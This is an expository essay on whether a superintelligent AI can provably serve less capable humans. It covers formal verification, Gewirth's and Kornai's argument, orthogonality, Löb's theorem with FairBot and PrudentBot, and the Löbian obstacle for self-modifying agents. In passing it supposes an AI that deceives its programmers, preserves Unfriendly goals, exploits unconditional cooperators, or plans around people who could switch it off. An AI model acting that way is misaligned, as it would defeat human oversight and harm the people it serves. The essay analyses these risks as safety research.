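# Can It Be Proved That a Smarter AI Will Serve Less Capable Humans?

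## What a proof of Friendliness would have to show

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that reliably benefits people, even after it has improved itself. The capital letter marks a technical sense, so a Friendly system need not be likeable. An Unfriendly AI is any powerful AI that doesn't meet this standard, whether it is hostile to people or indifferent to them. Friendly AI theory is the attempt to work out in advance how to build a Friendly AI and know that it is Friendly. It mainly concerns superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

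The term comes from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He ruled out solutions that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought they would fail in the long term. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013), published the work.

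Friendly AI theory is the search for circumstances in which a smarter party will provably serve a less capable one, its principal. The search would be easy if proof weren't required, because a weaker party sometimes has the advantage. For example, a good human chess player who starts far enough ahead can expect to beat any opponent. Sceptics ask what anyone has proved about Friendly AI and, if there are theorems, how reliable their axioms are and how good their definitions are. Cryptographers have already had trouble with definitions. They have proved ciphers secure, but attackers have then recovered the key by measuring a device's timing or power consumption, which the definition of security had left out.

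Advocates asked for proof because a machine smarter than its testers may find plans that none of them imagined. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that the stakes are too high to rely on even extensive testing combined with an intuition that good behaviour will carry over. The demand for proof rested on a presumption that a powerful AI is Unfriendly until someone shows otherwise. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) called this presumption the institute's "Scary Idea" and rejected it.

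### Proofs and proof checkers

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets us derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". No step requires judgement, so a program called a proof checker can check every line against the rules. A proof checker can be very small, and its work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof.

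Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. If ten moves are open at every step, there are 10²⁰ candidate proofs of twenty steps, while checking any one of them takes twenty comparisons. This asymmetry makes proof attractive when the prover is smarter than the checker. A superintelligence might find a proof that no human would have found. People could still confirm it with a proof checker, which persuasive wording can't affect, without understanding the idea behind it or trusting its author.

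Computer scientists have found a strong form of this asymmetry in a related setting, where a weak verifier questions its provers. Science News reported on a result known as MIP* = RE, which shows that two omniscient beings linked by quantum entanglement could convince an ordinary computer of answers that no computer could find. The theorem's own proof was an ordinary human one of 206 pages, according to Communications of the ACM, and its unfamiliar techniques left mathematicians unsure what to make of it.

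Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used the verification of computer chips as his model. Engineers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so they prove the design correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine verifying it. Neither could do this alone at the time, because a person reading billions of steps would eventually miss an error, and a program searching without guidance would face too many possibilities. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might combine both abilities when it rewrote its own code, and so keep its goals stable through many changes.

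A checker, however, confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. In *Logical Pinpointing*, Yudkowsky describes logic as the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. He prefers to call such conclusions "valid", because checking that something follows is different from comparing a belief with the universe. A flawless proof of Friendliness would show that Friendliness follows from certain premises, but those premises would need separate support.

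### The four parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee about how a machine will behave involves a system, a world model, a specification and a proof. The world model formally describes how actions lead to effects. The specification formally states what the system must or must not do, and the proof shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. A lift controller is simple enough to illustrate all four parts.

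- **System.** At each tick of a clock the controller opens the doors, closes them, starts the motor, stops it, or waits. It opens the doors only when the car is still, and starts the motor only when the doors are closed.
- **World model.** The lift begins with its doors closed and its car still. Each command has its named effect by the next tick, and nothing else moves the doors or the car.
- **Specification.** At no tick *t* are the doors open while the car is moving.
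- **Proof.** The condition holds at the first tick. Suppose that it holds at tick *t*. Opening happens only with a still car and leaves the car still. Starting happens only with closed doors and leaves them closed. Closing the doors or stopping the motor removes one half of the forbidden combination, and waiting changes nothing. The condition therefore holds at *t* + 1, and by induction at every tick.

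The theorem covers every sequence of button presses that passengers could make, whereas testing could only sample them. Someone might still get hurt. A technician may install an older version of the program. A worn brake may let the car drift while the doors are open, which the world model assumes cannot happen. The specification does not cover a hand caught between closing doors, and a lift that never moves would satisfy it. Requiring the lift to answer every call eventually would help, but the proof would then need another premise, for example that no passenger holds the doors open for ever.

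The trusted base of a formal proof is everything that must be right for the proof to establish what people think it does. One weakness within it is the specification gap, the difference between what a specification requires and what the people who wrote it care about. For the lift, the trusted base includes the definitions, the axioms, the models of the machine and the world, and the proof checker, and an engineer can inspect all of it in an afternoon.

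For an AI, the world model is already a research problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm's design used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this design, and a proof based on that simulation would not have accounted for it. A more intelligent search can find more designs of this kind.

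The model must also contain the AI. Standard mathematical treatments place an agent outside its environment and have the two exchange signals, but a real machine is part of the world, and its actions can alter the hardware it runs on. According to Soares and Fallenstein, even stating what learning means for such an agent is an open problem. The terms of a specification must also refer to something in the model. Even a simple goal like producing diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms, requires a rule for locating atoms in the way the AI represents the world. That rule is hard to write if the AI represents the world in terms of quantum physics.

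Soares and Fallenstein ask for something looser than a complete proof. They want to understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. They compare this to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching backwards through a tree of possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but practical chess programs approximate this search, and without Shannon's description it would be hard to justify confidence in any of them. No comparable account of general intelligence existed in 2014, and Soares and Fallenstein thought part of the work on one could begin before generally intelligent machines were built.

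### Who proves what

"Provably Friendly" is ambiguous about who does the proving. The most natural reading is that people prove, before they switch a superintelligence on, that it is or will become Friendly. They may use weaker AI systems as assistants, but an assistant weak enough to be safe may be unable to find the answer, and one strong enough to find it may be dangerous because people don't yet have the proof it is helping to produce. Proof checking eases this problem for part of the work. People can let an untrusted system search for a proof, because the checker will reject any step that breaks the rules, but the checker doesn't protect them if the system also writes the definitions. Soares and Fallenstein similarly warn against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is, and against giving any AI safety problem to a highly intelligent system that has incentives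 to deceive its programmers.

Alternatively, the AI could produce the proof about itself or a successor. Before making a major edit to its own code, it would prove that the edited version remained Friendly, though the proof might be one that no human could understand. This procedure only preserves Friendliness that the AI already has, and an Unfriendly AI could use it to preserve its own goals. If the AI offers the proof to people as evidence, they need to accept it because it is sound, but a superintelligence could probably convince them in other ways. They would also have to understand the theorem well enough to know that "Friendly" meant what they hoped.

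The theorem's scope is also unclear. Programmers might prove something about internal structure alone, for example that a particular data structure determines how strongly the AI believes each claim and that a debugging tool displays that structure correctly. Or they might prove that a rewrite leaves the goals unchanged. Such results are easier to state than results about the world, and they could be useful. But in 2001 Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by external behaviour, roughly what a human would call friendly, and deliberately left the internal design open. Inferring behaviour from structure takes a further argument, which again needs the world model. Even lying is hard to define by internal structure alone, because whether a message deceives depends partly on what the reader comes to believe.

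### How strong a guarantee could be

An absolute guarantee would hold in every case and rest on no assumption about the physical world. Yudkowsky described something close to this when he imagined a perfect Friendly AI that creates zero risk and gives its programmers no justified cause for anxiety. He said explicitly that he was picturing perfection, before considering any trade-offs. The lift theorem is weaker than an absolute guarantee because it doesn't cover a lift with a worn brake.

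A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of failure, but how reassuring that limit is depends on how often the system acts. If each action has at most a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the probability that *n* actions cause at least one is at most *n* × *p*. If *p* is one in a billion, the limit for a billion actions is 1, which rules out nothing. If the failures were independent and *p* were the exact rate, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. The limit also depends on the range of situations assumed in the calculation, and an AI that changes the world changes which situations arise.

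Most of the theorems that bear on Friendly AI are conditional guarantees: the system behaves well provided that stated assumptions hold. Writing *A* for those assumptions, the overall risk obeys

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | *A*) + P(not *A*).

A perfect proof that the system does no harm under *A* reduces the first term to zero and leaves the second unchanged. If engineers see a 5 per cent chance that some assumption is false, the proof alone cannot justify a ceiling below 5 per cent on the probability of harm. It does identify which assumptions they need to check, which testing often fails to do.

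*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2013, makes a version of this point. It supposes that researchers might obtain a provably Friendly design, but argues that implementing it would still involve compromises and errors. The machine itself would therefore not be provably Friendly, and its builders would need the same protections as for an unproved design. This seems right as a reason to keep other safeguards, but the proof would still be useful because it would remove one source of failure.

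### What "serve" could mean

A system can serve its principals by obeying them, by satisfying their preferences, or by doing what is actually good. To help separate these, Yudkowsky imagines a planet where which side of the road to drive on is a violent political issue between Dexters, who favour the right, and Sinisters, who favour the left. An obedient traffic controller sends cars to whichever side the legislature has ordered. A controller built to satisfy preferences would set aside the dispute and choose whichever side actually produces fewer accidents, since both parties want fewer.

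Obedience looks the easiest to formalise, since a specification can refer to commands and responses. Its classic failure is that the system takes a command too literally. Yudkowsky mentions the sceptic's scenario of an AI which, asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. A related but more modest property is corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction and shutdown by its principals without resisting or manipulating them. People can therefore stop a corrigible system even if it misunderstands an order.

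A proof that an AI will satisfy its principals' preferences must include some account of what they want and how the AI could learn it. A proof that it will do good must show still more. On Yudkowsky's account, a truly perfect Friendly AI would take the Friendly action even if all its programmers were wrong about which action that was. He also wanted any real Friendly AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about how independent of them it should be, so his conception draws on more than one sense of service. His working summary of the aim, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", was meant for human readers, not as a definition that a machine could use. Soares and Fallenstein add in a footnote that it would be more careful to speak of the interests of sentient beings, since they would not want to benefit humans at the expense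 of other animals or sentient machines. A system that served those broader interests could act against the preferences of the people it was built to serve.

A theorem about one kind of service does not carry over to the others. A proof of obedience needs premises about what the principals have ordered, and a proof of preference satisfaction needs premises about what they want. A proof that an AI will do good might conceivably need neither, if reason alone required every sufficiently intelligent agent to treat others well.

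## Proofs that any rational agent must respect others

The strongest guarantee anyone has claimed for a superintelligence is that its own rationality would restrain it. This claim draws on ethical rationalism, the view that reason alone can establish moral principles. If that view is right and an AI acts on what it can prove, greater intelligence would make the AI safer. In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the mathematical linguist András Kornai proposed to protect humanity from artificial general intelligence in this way, using an argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978).

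### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth takes the standpoint of someone who acts, and asks what that person must accept to avoid self-contradiction. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, in the minimal sense that I think it worth achieving. A burglar regards a burglary as good in this sense.
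3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with these goods, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. My ground for claiming the right is simply that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that all agents have the right.

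Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choices. Well-being means the general conditions of successful action, such as life, health, food, education and income. Gewirth's conclusion, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. It also requires them to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, if helping would not cause the helper a comparable loss.

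The argument shows that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, not that all agents actually have them. This weaker conclusion might be enough for AI safety, because people's safety would depend on what the AI accepted and acted on.

### From a need to a right

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2011) that Gewirth's claim met widespread scepticism. Even the least controversial part, that agents must value freedom and well-being, has critics. Donald Regan argues that an agent need not value a freedom nearly as broad as Gewirth supposes. An AI built for a single calculation, for instance, would need electricity and time to finish, but would hardly need the freedom to take up other projects.

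The move from needing something to having a right to it is more doubtful. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a handout for an ethics course, sets out Gewirth's defence as a proof by contradiction. If I deny that others ought to refrain from interfering with my freedom and well-being, I must accept that they may interfere, and so that I may go without them. But I have already accepted that I must have them, so the denial fails.

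In notes for a course at Pomona College, the lecturer replies that these statements don't conflict, because "I must have it" is about what I need and "others may withhold it" is about what others owe me. The lecturer also asks whether someone who needs a heart transplant to live is logically committed to thinking that she has a right to one. It seems that she isn't. Similarly, a chess player must protect her king to win, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent ought not to attack it.

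If "must" expresses a need, there is no contradiction. If it means that others ought to let me have these goods, the contradiction is real, but the argument has assumed the right it was supposed to prove. Gewirth answers that an agent who claims no right treats interference as acceptable, which nobody who wants to succeed can do. But an agent could fight interference without judging whether it is acceptable. A machine might make no claim on anyone and simply plan around people who could switch it off, as a sailor plans around bad weather.

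In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre also objected that claiming a right only makes sense in a society with rules that recognise such claims, and that not every society has had such rules. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* defends Gewirth by arguing that MacIntyre was attacking a position Gewirth did not hold.

### From one agent's claim to everyone's

Gewirth calls the right in step 4 "prudential" because the agent claims it to protect its own interests. To show that it is also a moral right, he examines the agent's grounds for claiming it. Suppose a superintelligence claims the right only because it is superintelligent. It must then grant that it would not have the right if it were less intelligent. But it would still be an agent that needed freedom and well-being, and by step 4 every agent must claim the right. It must therefore accept that being an agent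 is enough to have the right, and that people have it too.

This works if others have reason to respect the right, but a prudential claim may give them no such reason. "My agency gives me a reason to want you not to interfere" generalises to "each agent's agency gives that agent a reason to want others not to interfere". I can accept this and still have no reason to leave you alone. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised a version of this objection when she said that Gewirth treats reasons for action as essentially private. Beyleveld calls that reading unfounded in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*. He argues that Kantians who accept a binding requirement to take the means to one's ends must accept Gewirth's principle too.

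Gewirth needs one meaning of "right" that works in both step 4 and step 5. If a right binds other people, it is easy to extend to every agent but hard to derive from a need. The derivation is easy if a right merely expresses a need, but then extending it to every agent obliges nobody. I don't think the replies remove this difficulty.

### Kornai's bound

Kornai wanted to prove a limit on the harm an AI could do. He did not try to show that it would share human values or work for human benefit. Mathematicians have proved that no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals and however fast its hardware. Kornai hoped to bind AI to Gewirth's principle in the same way.

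Kornai ruled out physical barriers with a calculation. Natural mass extinctions happen about once in 10⁸ years, and he allowed an AI at most 10⁵⁶ logic operations a year. To be no more dangerous than nature, the AI could make at most one catastrophic error in 10⁸ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁶⁴ operations. The best measurements in physics are accurate to about twelve digits, so Kornai concluded that only mathematics could guarantee such a low error rate. The comparison is loose because measurement precision and a barrier's failure rate are different quantities. An AI that derives a moral theorem also runs on physical hardware, which can fail.

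Kornai made the proposal conditional on someone turning Gewirth's long philosophical argument into a formally verified proof. He wanted the proof to be fairly simple, since errors in long proofs can go unnoticed for years.

### What the computer checked

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote such a proof in Isabelle/HOL, a system for constructing and checking formal proofs. Their theorem states that, from every agent's standpoint, every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being. A standard laptop can verify the proof in under a second. They also used a program to find a small model in which all the axioms are true, which shows that the axioms are consistent.

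They did not set out to vindicate Gewirth. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wanted to show that a computer can handle an ambitious ethical theory, and they called the work a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim. To make the argument valid they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. These included:

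- **Goodness.** If a state of affairs is possible, it ought to be the case on the condition that it is good for some agent *a priori*, meaning roughly by definition.
- **Ought implies ought to be possible.** If something ought to be the case, it ought also to be possible.
- **Interference.** Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is impossible in the actual circumstances.

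The argument uses the goodness axiom to get from needs to rights. The formal language doesn't mark whose standpoint an "ought" belongs to, so the axiom turns what is necessarily good for me into what ought to be the case without qualification. A critic who rejects step 4 of Gewirth's prose argument can reject this axiom for the same reason.

The axiom is also stronger than it looks, because it implies that every possible state of affairs is good *a priori* for every individual. In the underlying logic, a conditional obligation requires its condition to hold in at least one possible world. The condition here is that something is good *a priori*, which the definitions make true in every world or in none, so it must be true in every world. The derivation in the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, begins by assuming that an individual acts on a purpose, but the steps that establish the right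 never use this assumption. Everything in the model's domain therefore has a right to freedom and well-being, whether or not it ever acts.

Under another axiom, any individual could lack freedom and well-being. The same steps then prove that every individual ought to lack them. The axioms can still be consistent because the logic allows conflicting obligations. This flaw doesn't refute Gewirth's own argument, and a better axiom might repair the formal version. But an AI that reasoned from these axioms would derive an obligation to deprive people of freedom and well-being as easily as an obligation to respect them, and the proof checker would accept both derivations.

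### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which conflicts with Kornai's hopes. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and none of these skills determines which ends to pursue. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions, and infers that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. Bostrom's case does not depend on Hume's view, because even if full rationality included moral insight, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational in that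 sense.

Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis by drawing out what denying it implies. If no highly capable machine could pursue some goal G, then a society with vast resources and a million years to spend would fail to build one that did, even if it could build equally capable machines with other goals. It is hard to see what would stop that society from succeeding. This is a good argument that such machines are possible, but it doesn't establish which goals the machines people actually build are likely to have.

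*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which almost any pairing is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples affect only the strong version. For example, if other agents respond to an AI's goals, the AI might gain by changing those goals so that it always honours contracts. This incentive to behave well comes from the other agents, so an AI powerful enough to ignore them might not have it.

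Moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, can reply that a superintelligence would discover and obey them. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this reply works only if the facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three, though Häggström allows that they might be true together. He also admits that his own defence of orthogonality is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

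Häggström was answering Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals as well as pursue them. It probably could, but it would need some standard for judging them. A machine that judged its goals by how many paperclips they would produce would keep the goal of making paperclips.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but a leopard hunting an antelope uses its intelligence for its own benefit. Even if intelligence always comes with values, those values need not include concern for others.

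### If the argument were valid and the AI ignored it

Kornai thought that Gewirth's argument, if free of error, would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it. But the comparison with squaring the circle fails, because no machine can square the circle, while a machine could violate Gewirth's principle and still run perfectly well, though it would be inconsistent. Kornai recognised this problem. He cited Robert Nozick's remark that someone willing to be called irrational can happily keep his old beliefs, and he noted that people eat cheesecake while knowing that they shouldn't.

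An AI would also have to recognise people as agents. Kornai observed that humans deny this status to many animals and have often denied it to one another. He tentatively suggested that an AI might treat anything that looks and acts like a purposive agent as one, but he had no proof that a rational AI would have to do so.

He relied on competition to deal with AIs that refuse to be rational. He hoped for a further theorem showing that any system of logic that could prove more than one containing Gewirth's argument would also prove Gewirth's conclusion. AIs that rejected the principle would then reason less well, and fitter AIs that respected it would restrain them. But an AI could prove the principle, keep all the deductive power that comes with it, and still not act on it, so the theorem would not put that AI at a disadvantage.

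Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, return to this difficulty, which they call "Hume's problem". They ask whether an AI's reasoning should control its drives or the other way round, and leave the answer to experiments in which the AI can only prove theorems. They expect a "safety dividend", meaning that more rational systems will be both more capable and safer. This would depend on the AI's reasoning controlling its drives. They say that much of their proposal is still a research plan.

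Gewirth's conclusion would guarantee a machine's behaviour only if engineers could show that the machine does whatever it proves it ought to do, and that it will continue to do so after modifying itself. If they could show that, they could also give the machine a direct rule against harming people. Gewirth's argument, if sound, might then give the machine a reason to keep the rule when it reflected on its goals, but it would obey the rule because of its design.

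## Agents that prove things about each other and about their successors

Logicians have studied idealised machines that act on what they prove, and only when they find a proof. Much of this work depends on a theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955. The theorem allows programs that read each other's code to cooperate, but it prevents a program from proving that a successor with the same logic is trustworthy.

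### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a theory can describe its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any string. Write □P for "T proves P", and T ⊢ P for the fact that T does prove P. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

In words, if T proves "if P is provable, then P", then T proves P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts T believes "if P is provable, then P" for every P, but T can prove it only when T also proves P. When P is "0 = 1", the statement amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so if T proved it, T would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

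The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent in T to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P. Then T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, then "L is provable" is also provable, since T can check the proof.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, then P is provable.
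4. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
5. But this is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can therefore prove that L is provable, and P follows from step 4.

### How two FairBots cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual advice is to defect, and when both players follow it, each gets 1.

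*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of this game in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both copies defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but two programs that simulate each other will never finish.

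Their simplest solution is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose that two separately written FairBots meet. Let A mean "the first cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first". The derivation is then short:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. So □A → B.
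2. For the same reason, □B → A.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem rules out the possibility that two FairBots both defect because neither finds a proof that the other will cooperate. This result depends on FairBot looking for a proof of cooperation. By the same derivation, a program that cooperated unless it could prove that its opponent would defect would defect against a copy of itself.

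FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves nothing false. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different logics. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation and argues that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by submitting a different program. For example, a player who switched to a program that always defects would get 1 instead of 2.

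An actual program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But brute-force search would be hopeless even for short proofs, so a practical FairBot would need a much better way to find the proof.

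### PrudentBot and the weaker party

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and his co-authors considered this a waste, because FairBot could defect and get 3. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

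CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests. PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger theory for the second test, namely Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would contain such a proof, and it can't rule out its own inconsistency.

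Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it doesn't. Given suitable payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks you should repay it by infecting your friends. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly, because then you might negotiate with it.

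People dealing with a superintelligence could be in the position of the virus, unable to work out what it will do by reading its code. They could ask it for a proof of its good behaviour and run a proof checker, but they would also need to make their own cooperation depend on the result. If they already rely on the AI for food and electricity and cannot withdraw, they cooperate unconditionally, and PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators. Even if they can withdraw, the AI would need to prove that they will cooperate with it, and people have no source code on which to base such a proof.

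Less capable humans might instead judge the AI by how it treats someone more capable than they are. A program called JustBot uses this strategy, cooperating with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot and nobody else. Similarly, an AI could treat a skilled auditor well and everyone else badly.

Even with perfectly readable code, the theorem concerns a game in which each side can hurt the other by defecting. A superintelligence that gains nothing from human cooperation isn't playing that game. If it is playing, mutual cooperation gives each side a payoff of 2, which is a fair trade between parties with separate interests. A Friendly AI would help even people who had nothing to trade. Barasz and his co-authors note that if you cared about viruses nearly as much as about your friends, you would no longer be in a Prisoner's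 Dilemma with the viruses. Similarly, an AI that cared about people wouldn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with them.

The paper says its results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because the programs it studies exchange source code with perfect reliability. The results also don't identify a best program, because for any program there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program.

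### The Gödel machine

A self-improving AI faces a related problem when it decides whether to rewrite itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for an AI that makes only rewrites it has proved to be useful. According to *2006* (2007), the machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a numerical measure of how well it is doing. Part of the software searches systematically for a program and a proof that switching to that program would increase utility. When it finds both, it makes the switch.

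A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber argues in *Gödel Machines* that each rewrite is "globally optimal", because the machine must first prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. It therefore cannot get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a provably larger one.

A Gödel machine's optimality is relative to its axioms and its utility function. Its designers can choose any utility function, so it could be very good at pursuing a terrible goal. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because its axioms must include arbitrary assumptions about how likely different worlds are. This seems right for predictions about the world, but a proof about what a piece of code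 will compute depends much less on such assumptions.

### The Löbian obstacle

The proofs become harder when the new program will also make decisions by finding proofs. A parent agent can't check what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because if it could predict every move, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The parent must therefore rely on general reasons to trust the successor. Soares and Fallenstein, who make this argument, call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict an agent smarter than oneself.

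Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose that an agent has some goal G, such as keeping everyone alive, and takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action achieves G. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory T. To build it, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G. It can try to reason like this:

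1. The successor will take an action b only if it has proved in T that b achieves G.
2. So if the successor takes b, then "b achieves G" is provable in T.
3. Whatever is provable in T is true.
4. So if the successor takes b, then b achieves G.

The parent cannot prove step 3, which for a particular action b is the statement "if it is provable in T that b achieves G, then b achieves G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T already proves that b achieves G. If T proved step 3 for every possible action, it would also prove that every action achieves G, including switching off a hospital's power. The parent could therefore approve the successor's actions only by proving itself that each one achieves G, which would waste the successor's extra intelligence.

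This difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, limits what the parent can prove. The successor may still be safe, and the designers, who trust T, can see that it is if they reason in a stronger theory. They could also programme the parent to accept any successor that follows the same rule, without requiring a proof. But then they would be vouching for the successor themselves, and the parent could not use the same shortcut for a successor with a different and perhaps better logic.

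The obstacle arises even when the successor is no smarter or is the same machine. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver points out that an agent can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning even before it modifies itself. One of his suggestions is to let the new agent think but not act, which might mean preventing a machine from rewriting certain parts of its code.

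The problem extends beyond Peano arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences. Many of them include the axiom "if I know P, then P", which has the same form as the premise of Löb's theorem. The paper offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency while keeping an account of knowledge and belief that it presents as defensible.

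### Three ways round it

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ contain Tₙ plus axioms saying that everything provable in Tₙ is true. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor using T₉₉ is trustworthy, because its axioms say that everything provable in T₉₉ is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after a hundred rewrites the agent using T₀ has no weaker theory in the sequence to pass on, so an AI expected to improve itself indefinitely would have to stop.

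Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and their deductive power never falls below a fixed level. Weaver considers the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". It isn't clear that anyone would want to rely on them in a real machine.

Another approach is to use probabilities instead of proofs. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 that an agent can consistently have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. If its probability for a statement is strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain that this probability is between *a* and *b*. It can know its probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

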